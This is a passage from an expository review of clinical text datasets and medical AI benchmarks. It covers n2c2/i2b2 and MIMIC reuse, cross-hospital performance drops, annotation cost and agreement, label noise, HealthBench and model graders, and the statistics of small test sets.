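The second route was a series of competitions called shared tasks, in which research teams receive the same notes and try to reproduce the reference labels. The research centre i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) started the series in 2006. Harvard Medical School now runs it as n2c2, the National NLP Clinical Challenges, and gives approved users access to most of the older data. According to n2c2, the notes have made hundreds of articles possible.

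The table shows some of the datasets. The 2022 entry is from *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner, 2023), and the others are from n2c2's *Data Sets*.

| Year | Task | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Obesity and related diseases | 1,237 discharge summaries | Partners |
| 2010 | Problems, tests and treatments | 826 labeled reports | Partners, Beth Israel Deaconess, University of Pittsburgh |
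| 2012 | Order of events | 310 discharge summaries | Partners, Beth Israel Deaconess |
| 2014 | De-identification and heart disease risk | 1,304 records of 296 patients | Partners |
| 2018 | Choosing patients for clinical trials | Records of 288 patients | The 2014 dataset |
| 2018 | Harmful effects of drugs | 505 discharge summaries | MIMIC-III |
| 2022 | Social circumstances, such as housing and drug use | 4,405 social history sections | MIMIC-III, University of Washington |

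The organisers often chose patients to suit the task. Everyone in the 2008 dataset was overweight or diabetic, and the 2014 patients all had diabetes. For the 2018 drug task, they searched MIMIC-III for records with a billing code for a harmful drug effect. Selecting patients this way gives a system enough examples to find, but the notes are not representative even of the hospital that supplied them.

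A dataset can also change after publication. *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* reports that the 2010 i2b2 dataset lost its Pittsburgh notes, which left 170 notes for training and 256 for testing, down from 349 and 477. n2c2 attributes the cut to restrictions from an ethics board. Papers that report scores on "2010 i2b2" may therefore have used different test notes.

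### One set of notes, many benchmarks

De-identified notes are hard to get, so researchers often add new labels to notes that are already available. The 2018 trial-selection task reused patients from the 2014 task, and 814 of the 978 files in the 2011 task came from the 2010 one. emrQA, a question-answering dataset, consists of questions and answers that software generated from existing i2b2 labels. Another team later turned emrQA into a reading test, with a slightly different split between training and test items.

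Even more datasets derive from MIMIC. The ShARe/CLEF challenge of 2014 used notes from MIMIC-II, an earlier release, and *Annotation and extraction of age and temporally-related events from clinical histories* describes further labeling of 138 of those discharge summaries. Yan, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Benchmarks in Medical Tasks*, mention SynDial. Its name doesn't show its link to the Boston hospital, but it consists of invented doctor-patient conversations that a language model wrote from MIMIC-IV records.

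The 2014 dataset on heart disease risks, the 2018 dataset on choosing trial patients and emrQA test different tasks, but they share many of the same notes and therefore many of the same patients. The notes also follow the habits of doctors in the same hospital group. A system could easily do well on all three tests and still be unable to read notes with an unfamiliar layout.

Models trained on text from the same source as a test set can also have an advantage. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) lists MIMIC-III among the training data of two medical language models, ClinicalBERT and GatorTron. Either model may therefore have been trained on the discharge summaries in the 2018 drug task, though without the reference labels. In the 2022 shared task, a leading team from Microsoft gave its model extra training on MIMIC-III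 notes. Familiarity with a hospital's style is a legitimate advantage if the system will be used there, but it makes the score overestimate performance at other hospitals.

### A census from 2024

*Clinical Text Datasets for Medical Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the widest count of available text. The team screened 3,962 papers and 239 tasks from NLP challenges, and found 192 datasets whose makers said they were publicly available. When the team asked for them, it obtained 91, and another 14 were available under regulated access. It could not get the remaining 87, so a search of the literature alone would have overstated the supply considerably.

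The available datasets held over 10 million records in nine languages. They came from 14 countries, none of them in Africa or Oceania. Intensive care was the most common clinical area, with 18 datasets, followed by respiratory disease with 13 and cardiovascular disease with 11.

These figures are now more than two years old, and hospitals have released more text since. *GS-BrainText* (Alex, Grover and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 8,511 brain scan reports from five regional health boards in Scotland. Clinical staff and a medical student labeled 2,431 of them for 24 conditions. The paper also mentions two much larger collections from 2025, one of about 1.3 million Scottish reports and images and one of about 85,000 reports from three American academic centres. Software produced the labels in both, so they are poorly suited to scoring other software. *Synoptic reporting by summarizing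 cancer pathology reports using large language models* used a smaller release, with 40 expert-labeled notes on breast and pancreatic cancer, as an outside test.

### German as an example

Researchers can get very little of the text that German hospitals write. One of the best-known datasets, CARDIO:DE, consists of 500 doctors' letters from the cardiology department of Heidelberg University Hospital. Another, BRONCO150, has 150 discharge summaries of cancer patients from Berlin and Tübingen. Its sentences are shuffled so that readers cannot easily reconstruct a patient's history. The shuffled text can still be used to test whether a system finds diagnoses and drugs in individual sentences, but not whether it can summarise a hospital stay or tell which treatment came first.

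Lenz, Ustjanzew and colleagues (2025), in *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, released a dataset from the university hospital in Mainz that anyone can download. To make this possible, they used only letters about men with prostate cancer who had been dead for at least ten years in 2023. They removed names, addresses and exact admission dates, along with details that could point to relatives or genetic diseases. They then kept only the passages that summarise the diagnoses, and shifted the remaining dates.

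The resulting dataset has 149 short passages from 25 patients, and passages from the same patient partly repeat each other. The patients had died by 2013, so the letters predate more than a decade of changes in cancer treatment. The dataset can still show whether a model can read German urologists' abbreviations and assign the right code, but it cannot show much about women, children or current care.

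The three datasets come from specialist departments of university hospitals. A system could do well on all of them and still do poorly on a German family doctor's notes, which may be a few words long and written for a reader who already knows the patient.

### Care that rarely appears

General practice is the most underrepresented setting relative to the amount of care it provides. Discharge summaries were the most common type of note in the American scoping review, used in 17 of the 47 tasks. Patients who see only their family doctor don't have discharge summaries. Privacy may be part of the reason for the gap, since the primary-care notes in the Antwerp study had far more identifiers per note than the hospital notes.

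The 2016 psychiatry shared task used 1,000 intake notes, but ethics board restrictions prevent n2c2 from releasing them to anyone outside the original challenge.

Paediatric data is also scarce. Apart from the newborns in MIMIC-III, Yan and colleagues list a Chinese database of about 13,000 patients from the children's hospital of Zhejiang University, who were also in intensive care. Children seen only in outpatient clinics, for asthma for example, are unlikely to appear in either database.

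Small hospitals and poorer countries are missing from the available text partly because preparing a dataset requires ethics review, de-identification software and staff with time to check the results. A large university hospital can spread those costs over many research projects. Wu and colleagues warn that limited access to text also keeps researchers in poorer regions from taking part, which could make the gap harder to close.

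### What happens when a system changes hospitals

These gaps would matter less if systems worked equally well everywhere. Several studies have tested this by training a system on notes from one place and scoring it on notes from another. The F1 scores below are out of 100.

In the 2022 shared task, teams trained systems on MIMIC-III notes to extract patients' social circumstances. The best F1 score was 90.1 on other MIMIC-III notes and 77.4 on notes from the University of Washington. The 12.7-point difference is only partly due to the change of hospital. The MIMIC-III test notes were a random sample, but Lybarger and colleagues had used software to select most of the Washington notes for being varied and informative. This increased the share of patients with problems such as homelessness, which were harder to extract. The types of note also differed, since the MIMIC-III text came from discharge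 summaries and the Washington text mostly from emergency departments.

When teams could also train on Washington notes, the best score on a random sample from Washington was 88.9, nearly as high as on MIMIC-III. The Washington notes were therefore not unusually difficult for a system trained on similar ones.

*Large language models to identify social determinants of health* reports a similar drop. Its best system for detecting any mention of social circumstances scored 70 on new patients from the hospital system where the team developed it, and 57 on MIMIC-III. These are macro-F1 scores, which average the results for seven labels and give each the same weight, however rare it is. The score for housing fell from 55 to 0, which accounts for about 8 of the 13 points and makes the system useless for finding patients with housing problems in MIMIC-III. The score for relationships, which covers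 whether a patient is married, barely changed, from 93 to 91.

### Variation within Scotland

Differences between hospitals can be large even within one national health service. Alex and colleagues tested EdIE-R, a program that uses hand-written rules to find conditions in brain scan reports, on data from all five health boards in GS-BrainText.

| Health board | Labeled reports | F1 |
|---|---|---|
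| Fife | 108 | 98.1 |
| Lothian | 143 | 96.4 |
| Grampian | 521 | 89.2 |
| Greater Glasgow and Clyde | 1,009 | 87.0 |
| Tayside | 650 | 86.1 |

The developers wrote the rules using reports from Lothian and refined them on reports from Tayside, yet the program did worst in Tayside. It did best in Fife, whose reports they had not used. The published figures imply that it missed two of 107 labels in Fife and added two wrong ones, while in Tayside it missed 13 of 190 and added 44 wrong ones. The mix of conditions does not obviously explain the difference, because the two most common and easiest conditions made up a similar share of the labels in both places.

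The labels may explain part of the difference in scores between health boards. At least two people labeled every report from Fife and Lothian, the two boards with the highest scores, but only about 10% of reports from the other three. If the reports labeled by one person had more mistakes in their labels, the program would have lost points there for some correct answers. All the annotators worked by correcting the program's output, which probably raised its scores for all five boards.

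Scores also rose with patients' age, from 77.6 for those under 50 to 86.6 for those aged 50 to 69 and 91.7 for those over 70. Radiologists hedge more when they see possible signs of a stroke in a young person, with phrases such as "this may possibly be", which are hard to classify with rules as a diagnosis or not. The program scored above 95 for shrinkage of the brain and for disease of its small blood vessels, but 22.2 for bleeding from a burst aneurysm. Only seven reports had that label, so the low score is weak evidence of the program's accuracy on it, but a hospital that wants to find such patients still can't rely on the overall score of 88.8.

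### American and Pakistani notes

Hasheminasab and colleagues compared public American datasets with 200 notes from the Shaukat Khanum cancer hospitals in Pakistan. Local clinicians labeled the notes. The team trained four medical language models on either the 2010 i2b2 notes or the Pakistani ones to mark problems, tests and treatments. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model | Trained and tested on American notes | Trained on American notes, tested on Pakistani ones | Trained and tested on Pakistani notes |
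|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 83.8 | 58.0 | 78.2 |
| BioMegatron | 86.6 | 71.1 | 83.3 |
| ClinicalBERT | 87.0 | 68.6 | 81.4 |
| BioBERT | 86.7 | 69.7 | 83.2 |

All four lost at least 15 points on the Pakistani notes and recovered most of the loss after training on local ones. Models trained on Pakistani notes also lost points on the American ones, scoring between 42 and 62, so the Pakistani notes were not simply harder to read.

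The two sets differ in more than country. The American notes were discharge summaries, while three quarters of the Pakistani ones were structured progress notes, and many more of the Pakistani patients presumably had cancer. Different people also wrote the reference labels. If one team marks "severe chest pain" as the problem and the other marks only "chest pain", a model trained on the first convention loses points under the second even when it finds the right problem.

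Unlike the trained models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored higher on the Pakistani notes (91.0) than on the American ones (76.7), with no training on either. Its scores should not be ranked against those of the trained models, because the published figures suggest that the team averaged them differently. ChatGPT's recall is identical to its accuracy in every comparison, which happens when recall is weighted by how common each label is, but this is not true of the other models.

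ChatGPT's improvement on the local notes is more credible because it also appeared in a question-answering test that scored every model by how much its wording overlapped with the expected answer. ChatGPT scored 62.6 on emrQA and 74.2 on the Pakistani notes, while the trained models fell from above 93 to between 29 and 60. Hasheminasab and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's varied training helped it handle unfamiliar notes, and that it lost marks on the American benchmarks for sensible answers in the wrong form. They present this as a hypothesis because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data.

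### Whether general models still have this problem

A model trained on one hospital's labeled notes can lose accuracy elsewhere because it has also learned that hospital's conventions, as the Antwerp de-identification software apparently had. A general model that works from written instructions has not learned one hospital's conventions this way, so there is less reason to expect its accuracy to drop sharply at another hospital.

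Larger models may lose less accuracy on notes from a new source, but the evidence is mixed. In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, an older type of language model, and several versions of Meta's LLaMA on the same notes, most of them from clinics in Texas. They then tested the models on 50 notes from the 2010 i2b2 dataset, which they had not used in training. On finding medical terms, BERT's score fell from 92.1 on the Texas notes to 79.8, while the largest LLaMA 3 model's fell from 93.2 to 87.2. On linking those terms to details such as doses and dates, both models lost about 19 points.

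Even this test included notes from a hospital represented in the training data. Some of the i2b2 notes come from Beth Israel Deaconess, and Hu and colleagues had included 25 MIMIC-III notes from the same hospital in the training data.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* tested a general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on Japanese primary care notes. Claude scored 87.5 after seeing a few examples, and a smaller model trained on 500 local notes scored 90.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that a general model can do well in a language and setting that public datasets barely cover, at least on a narrow task. But the study did not compare clinics, so it does not show how much accuracy varies between them.

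These studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models are much stronger, so the 15-point losses of ClinicalBERT and its relatives are not a reliable estimate for them. Differences between hospitals may still matter, because a model can't work out from general ability alone what a private abbreviation means in one clinic. Alex and colleagues cite earlier work in which the performance of both rule-based and neural systems varied between Scottish sites. To measure how much performance still varies, researchers would need to give one current model the same instructions on notes of the same type from several hospitals, and have the same annotators label all of them.

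## What expert annotation costs and how it shapes the labels

To turn a collection of notes into a test, someone has to write down the right answers. Suppose the task is to list the drugs that the woman with heart failure in the invented admission note is taking. One annotator might include furosemide because her doctor prescribed it, while another might leave it out because she ran out last week. Metformin raises the same problem, since the doctor has just paused it. Both readings are sensible, but the reference label can reflect only one.

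Teams therefore write guidelines that settle such cases in advance. The annotators practise on a few notes and compare their answers, and the team rewrites any rule they understood differently. Two annotators then label each note independently, and the team measures how often they agree. Finally, the annotators discuss the notes they labelled differently, or a third person decides. This step is called adjudication.

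In *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries*, a psychiatrist with 20 years of experience and a language-processing researcher separately marked which sentences described symptoms, a response to treatment or a hospital stay, and when each event happened. They agreed most often on explicit statements of time, then settled their differences by discussion.

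### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who agree on 90% of notes may both be reading carefully, or they may both be answering "no" to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of inter-annotator agreement, corrects for this. Suppose that two clinicians decide whether each of 100 notes describes a confused patient:

| | Clinician B: yes | Clinician B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: yes | 10 | 5 | 15 |
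| Clinician A: no | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 notes, so the observed agreement, *p*<sub>o</sub>, is 0.90. Each says yes to 15% of notes. If they answered at random at that rate, they would both say yes 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time and both say no 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time. The agreement expected by chance, *p*<sub>e</sub>, is therefore 0.745, and

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

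A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If half the patients had been confused and the clinicians had still agreed on 90 notes, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80. Kappas from datasets with different shares of positive cases are therefore hard to compare. The correction for chance can be large. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used three language models to sort scoring criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so the kappa was only about 0.43, using a version for more than two raters.

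Agreement also depends on what the annotators are looking for. In *Developing a manually annotated clinical document corpus to identify phenotypic information*, a study of notes on inflammatory bowel disease, agreement between clinicians was 0.83 for diagnoses but 0.61 for signs and symptoms. A diagnosis usually has a name, but patients can describe the same pain in many ways. Dataset makers therefore have a reason to test what is easy to label, even if clinicians need more help with something else.

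Without a measure of agreement between annotators, a reader can't tell whether the task had a clear answer. *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text* (Liu, Blake and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that used software to fill disease registries. In 12 of them, experts or other annotators labeled documents by hand. Only three of the 12 reported a kappa (0.75, 0.84 and 0.96), and two used a single annotator. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two people who follow the same faulty guideline will make the same mistakes.

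### Minutes, wages and confidentiality

Short texts are quick to label. In *Using Large Language Models to Annotate Complex Cases of Social Determinants*, annotators spent an average of 1.38 minutes on each of 539 notes, many of them only one to five sentences long. Adjudication took from under a minute to more than 20 minutes per note. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* estimates that labeling 100 radiology reports takes three hours, or just under two minutes each, and that this time halves as annotators get used to the task. The 316 bowel disease notes took longer, 28 hours in total or more than five minutes each. Questions about a patient's whole history take longest. *MedAlign* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that reviewing one patient's record to answer a question can take over 30 minutes, not counting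 the time to write the answer.

Pay varies even more than time. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019) paid doctors an average of $14 to $19 an hour, depending on the task, to write, answer and check questions about published trials. *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023) paid three freelancers just over $3,700 in total, or about $27 an hour, to judge summaries of medical research. For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, physicians in Bangladesh earned about 360 to 450 taka (roughly $3 to $4) an hour, a little more than the starting pay of a government doctor there.

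The two projects on medical research could hire through the open market because anyone may read a published trial, but a hospital can't post its patients' notes on a freelancing site. Spasic and Nenadic (2020), in *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, discuss crowdsourcing, in which many people each label a few items online. In one study of a medical task, the crowd agreed less than experts did but well beyond chance. Spasic and Nenadic conclude that privacy undermines the method for clinical notes, even where the quality might be good enough.

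Privacy rules make labels scarcer as well as notes, because every annotator needs approval to read gated notes. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* recruited 15 clinicians over two years to judge 300 samples from MIMIC-III. Ten of them quit, partly because the course required for access was hard to complete and partly because the labeling was difficult. The 300 samples were meant as a pilot but became the final dataset after about 15 months of work.

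To see how the costs add up, suppose that a hospital wants labels for 500 notes, that each takes 20 minutes, and that two clinicians label every note. They need

500 × 20 minutes × 2 = 20,000 minutes ≈ 333 hours.

Suppose two clinicians each spend 20 minutes annotating each of 500 notes. At an assumed $150 an hour, their work costs $50,000 before adjudication. If they disagree on a fifth of the notes and a third clinician spends 20 minutes on each of those, adjudication adds $5,000. Writing the guidelines and training the annotators cost extra. If the task took two minutes per note, the initial annotation would cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, so a team on a fixed budget can afford ten times as many notes if it asks an easier question.

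Chaturvedi, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification*, say that clinical research teams typically annotate 200 to 500 documents, and that they choose the number based on time and money rather than by calculating how many they need.

### Access or labeling

Teams with plenty of notes still label very few of them. Spasic and Nenadic reviewed 110 studies, published between January 2015 and August 2018, that trained systems on clinical text. Most used hundreds or thousands of documents. One study used 562 of the 2.5 million documents available, another 500 of 188,843, and a third 2,159 of 24 million. Spasic and Nenadic give the effort of annotation as the main reason.

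Permission to read another million notes would not have enlarged these teams' datasets. But the review could only include researchers who had obtained notes, mostly from their own institutions, so it doesn't measure how many others privacy rules had stopped. Some of the unused documents were presumably irrelevant to the question. The review also concerns training data, which current language models need less of because they can work from written instructions, though testing them still requires reference labels.

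For a researcher inside a hospital, the cost of labeling usually limits a dataset's size more than access to notes does, but access has more effect on how representative the dataset is. Labeling 500 notes from ten hospitals costs little more than labeling 500 from one, and the result covers a much wider range of care. A team with notes from only one hospital can't get that range, however many hours clinicians spend labeling. Outside researchers have to get access to notes before labeling costs matter to them.

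### Cheaper labels and their biases

Hospitals produce some labels in the course of their work. The larger datasets in Spasic and Nenadic's review mostly relied on these labels, such as diagnosis codes, readmissions and deaths in hospital. Deaths are reliable labels because they are a matter of record, but diagnosis codes are less reliable because they reflect billing rules as well as the patient's condition.

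Chaturvedi and colleagues used diagnosis codes to label discharge notes from MIMIC-III because manual annotation would have taken too long. A note counted as positive for high blood pressure if the patient had the code for "unspecified essential hypertension", as 20,703 patients did. But under the American coding rules of the time, a patient with both high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease received a combined code instead. Such a patient's note could say "hypertension" and still count as negative, so a system that read it correctly would be scored as wrong.

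Researchers can also save on annotation by turning old labels into new questions. Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018) built the best-known example, *emrQA*, from the i2b2 labels. They collected questions that doctors and other medical experts ask about records, partly by polling physicians at the US Veterans Administration. They then replaced specific terms with blanks to make 680 templates, such as "What is the dosage of |medication|?" A physician annotated each template with a formal statement of its meaning, so that software could find the existing labels that answered it. If annotators had already marked nitroglycerin and its dose of 40 mg in a note, the software filled in the drug's name and took the line containing the dose as the answer.

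The method produced 455,837 question-answer pairs from 2,425 notes with very little new expert work. For *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018), eleven medical students wrote 5,696 questions about 71 patient records by hand and answered only 1,747 of them. Bardhan, Roberts and Wang found in *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (2024) that emrQA was by far the most used dataset of its kind, and that all the large ones rely on templates.

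emrQA tests less than its number of pairs suggests. About 87% of the pairs come from 686 notes that already had labels for drugs or for the relations between problems, tests and treatments. Answers were available for only 53% of the question types because earlier annotators hadn't labeled many of the things doctors asked about, so the dataset leaves those out. Two experts who checked answers against the notes for *Clinical Reading Comprehension* (2020) found that some omitted the key phrase or included irrelevant text. Because emrQA copies whole lines around a label, an answer can also begin or end in the middle of a sentence.

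Using one annotator per note instead of two halves the cost of labeling, but that person's habits become the standard of correctness, and nobody can measure how unusual they are. A common compromise is to have a second person label a sample, as the Scottish brain scan project did for three of its health boards. This gives an estimate of how much the annotators disagree but leaves most of the labels uncorrected.

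Teams can also save effort through active learning, in which software chooses the notes a system would learn most from. These notes tend to take longer to label, which reduces the saving. The method suits training better than testing because the chosen notes are not a representative sample. The University of Washington notes in the 2022 shared task had the same problem.

### How wrong labels change a score

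Suppose that each item has a yes-or-no label and that 10% of the labels are wrong at random. A perfect system disagrees with every wrong label, so it scores 90%. A system that is right on 90% of items gets a mark when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

In general, a system with true accuracy *a*, tested on labels with error rate *e*, has an expected score of

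*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

The gap between the two systems shrinks from ten points to eight, but their order stays the same. An evaluator who knows the error rate can invert the formula to recover the true accuracy. With more than two possible labels, a wrong prediction matches a wrong label less often, so the 90% system would score between 81% and 82%.

Errors in medical labels are rarely random. Annotators make more mistakes on vague notes, which are also hard for software, and billing codes go wrong in the same way each time. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a system that makes exactly the same mistakes will score 100%, while a perfect system will score 90%.

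Using a language model to write reference labels can greatly reduce annotation work. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* estimates that a person would need 63 to 126 hours to label 4,200 radiology reports for training, while GPT-5.3 Chat could label them for about $76, plus six to 12 hours of work on the prompt. The main danger of using such labels as a test is that scores would measure agreement with GPT-5.3. A model from the same family may make the same errors and score too high, while a better model would lose marks wherever it corrects them.

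Asking clinicians to check a software draft reduces the problem, but people tend to accept plausible suggestions they would not have written themselves. This probably happened with the Scottish brain scan reports.

### What clinicians asked for at Stanford

Some teams have paid for better labels. For MedAlign, Fleming and colleagues asked 15 clinicians at Stanford's medical centre what they would want an AI assistant to do with a patient's record. They submitted 1,314 instructions, and 983 remained after the team removed near-duplicates. More than two thirds were requests to find and summarise information, such as the most recent annual check-up. Only 17% resembled the questions in medical licensing exams.

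The team collected the instructions without showing clinicians any records, which let more people take part without exposing patients' data. Software then searched for records that suited each instruction. For 74% of the instructions that could apply to patients in general, at least one of its top five results was relevant. Clinicians wrote reference answers for the resulting 303 instructions, using the records of 276 patients.

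This saving changed the mix of tasks. Instructions that applied only to patients with a particular condition dropped out before anyone answered them. Care planning made up 14% of the 983 instructions but 7% of those with answers, and help with diagnosis fell from 33 instructions to four. The original instructions were already uneven across specialties, with 402 from radiologists and three from primary care doctors.

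Experts also differed on what a good answer looks like. Asked whether a patient had ever taken a statin, one clinician listed four statins and the side effects of each. Another named two and said they had been stopped because they caused muscle pain and did not work. A third only confirmed that the patient had taken those two. All three count as reference answers, but a system that gave the third answer would look incomplete when compared with the first.

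Nine clinicians judged answers from six language models. For 50 instructions, three of the clinicians ranked the same answers, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### HealthBench and its harder successor

For HealthBench, OpenAI put its effort into labels rather than patient records. It worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote rubrics, or lists of scoring criteria, for 5,000 conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, such as whether an answer recommends emergency care when the symptoms warrant it. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes the conversations as largely model-generated. Since they contain no confidential records, physicians anywhere could work on them.

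A rubric breaks a vague judgement into smaller ones, but physicians still disagree about those. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether a particular answer met a particular criterion. The decisions covered 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, and the physicians did not all agree on 22.5% of them. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of pairs. This gives a rough kappa of a little under 0.4.

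Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, while 82% was specific to the case or unexplained. Choosing more reliable annotators would therefore not reduce disagreement much. Cases with missing context or ambiguous wording had more than twice the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Clearer cases could reduce disagreement somewhat, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of it.

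*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from OpenAI, is closer to clinical work. In its conversations, physicians bring ChatGPT the kinds of task they meet at work, such as a question about a patient's care or a document to write. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric. The team chose 525 conversations from 15,079 candidates, partly because they were difficult for OpenAI's recent models. Difficult conversations are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as among the candidates, and in about a third of the benchmark's conversations the physicians were trying to make the model fail.

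To see what this does to a score, suppose that 20% of the candidates were difficult, which would make 70% of the benchmark difficult. A model that scores 90% on ordinary conversations and 40% on difficult ones would average

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

on the candidates, but

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%

on the benchmark. The selection leaves room for future models to improve, which was the purpose, but the score is not an estimate of how well a model answers the questions clinicians usually ask. An evaluator could reweight the results if OpenAI published which conversations it counted as difficult and how common they were among the candidates.

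Choosing conversations that OpenAI's models handled badly also puts those models at a disadvantage against competitors with different weaknesses. Even so, OpenAI's own system scored highest at release. *MDIA* (2026) gives that system's score as 59.0 out of 100, compared with 43.7 for physicians, who had unlimited time and access to the web. The selection probably favours the physicians in that comparison, since nobody selected conversations that physicians found hard. But scoring written answers against a checklist rewards thoroughness, and a busy doctor may see no reason to mention everything on the list.

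### When a model does the grading

Having physicians grade every new model against tens of thousands of criteria is impractical, so HealthBench and many other benchmarks use a language model as the grader. *MedHELM* uses a jury of three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model scores each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score is the average of the nine ratings. Bedi and colleagues estimated that the jury costs about $770 to $960 for each model tested.

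To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers on the same three scales, with at least two clinicians per answer. The measure of agreement was an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and around 0 when their scores are unrelated.

| Agreement with clinicians | All 56 answers | 31 clinical notes | 25 answers to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore, a formula for similarity of meaning | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
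| Other clinicians | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The preprint presents the jury's agreement with the clinicians (0.47) as higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another (0.43). The published version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), also says the jury outperformed the clinicians, but it acknowledges that 0.47 "may appear modest" and describes the jury as matching human evaluators.

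Even "matching" overstates what this evidence shows. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so its agreement with clinicians could be much lower than their agreement with each other. On clinical notes, the jury did worse than the clinicians. A score above 0.43 also doesn't show that a grader is better than a doctor, because BERTScore exceeds 0.43 too, and it only compares an answer with a reference text and cannot check whether either is medically sound.

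The two figures also measure different things. Bedi and colleagues compared the jury with the average of the clinicians' scores, but compared the clinicians with each other in pairs. An average is easier to agree with because individual noise partly cancels out. Suppose shared judgement and personal noise each account for half the variance in every clinician's score. Any two clinicians then have a correlation of 0.5, but one clinician and the average of two others have a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, solely because averaging reduces the noise. The jury's own score is also an average, which gives it a further advantage over a single clinician.

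HealthBench has a fairer test of graders, which compares the model's decisions with those of individual physicians, and each physician's decisions with those of the others who judged the same case. *MeditronFO* (2026) used this test on Gemma-4-31B, a model with downloadable weights, and reported an F1 score of 0.698, against 0.672 for the physicians. The test covers 29,511 cases rather than 56, so the result is much better evidence that a model can agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

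Model graders that agree with physicians can still miss errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted false statements into copies of answers to HealthBench questions, then had three strong models from different families grade the originals and the altered copies. The graders did not always agree on which version was better, even though only one contained a planted error.

The choice of grader also affects the scores. When *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade another model's answers on one part of HealthBench, the score was 6.4 points lower than the one OpenAI had published for that model. The paper therefore compares models only when the same grader has scored them all. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted HealthBench Professional scores because automated graders can favour longer answers.

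## What small test sets can and cannot show

Many medical benchmarks have only a few hundred items because clinicians' time is expensive. A system's score on so few items can differ from its true accuracy because of random error from the chance selection of items, or bias in how the team chose or labeled them. Adding more items in the same way reduces the random error but not the bias.

The earlier test set with too many inpatient notes gave a score 14 points too high for the clinic. If that set had 100 notes, random error would typically shift the score by up to 7 points. With 10,000 notes, random error would typically shift the score by less than one point, but the 14-point bias would remain. Adding notes doesn't remove systematic label errors either.

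### The margin around a score

Suppose that a system's true accuracy is *p* and that the test is a random sample of *n* independent items. The standard error of the score, which measures its typical random error, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

About 95% of the time, the score is within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. At 80% accuracy, that margin is 7.8 points either way with 100 items and 2.5 points with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. For the hypothetical 500-note annotation project that cost $55,000, reducing the margin from 3.5 points to 1.8 would raise the cost to $220,000.

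In practice nobody knows *p*, so people put the score in its place. This works badly when there are few items or the score is close to 0% or 100%. A system that gets 20 out of 20 right would have a standard error of zero, as if 20 items had proved it infallible. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true accuracy that could plausibly have produced the score. If *s* is the score and *z* is 1.96, it runs between

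(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 20 out of 20, that gives 84% to 100%.

### Comparing two models

Two models usually answer the same items, and only the items on which exactly one of them is right can separate them. Say that on 100 items both models are right on 76 and both are wrong on 4. Model A alone is right on 16 and model B alone on 4, so A scores 92% and B scores 80%. If *d* is the share of items on which they disagree in this way and *δ* is the difference in their scores, the standard error of the difference is

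√((*d* − *δ*²) / *n*) = √((0.20 − 0.0144) / 100) ≈ 0.043.

A's lead is therefore 12 points, with an interval from about 4 to 20. The two models' separate intervals overlap, so a reader who compared only those intervals could wrongly conclude that there was no difference in the test results.

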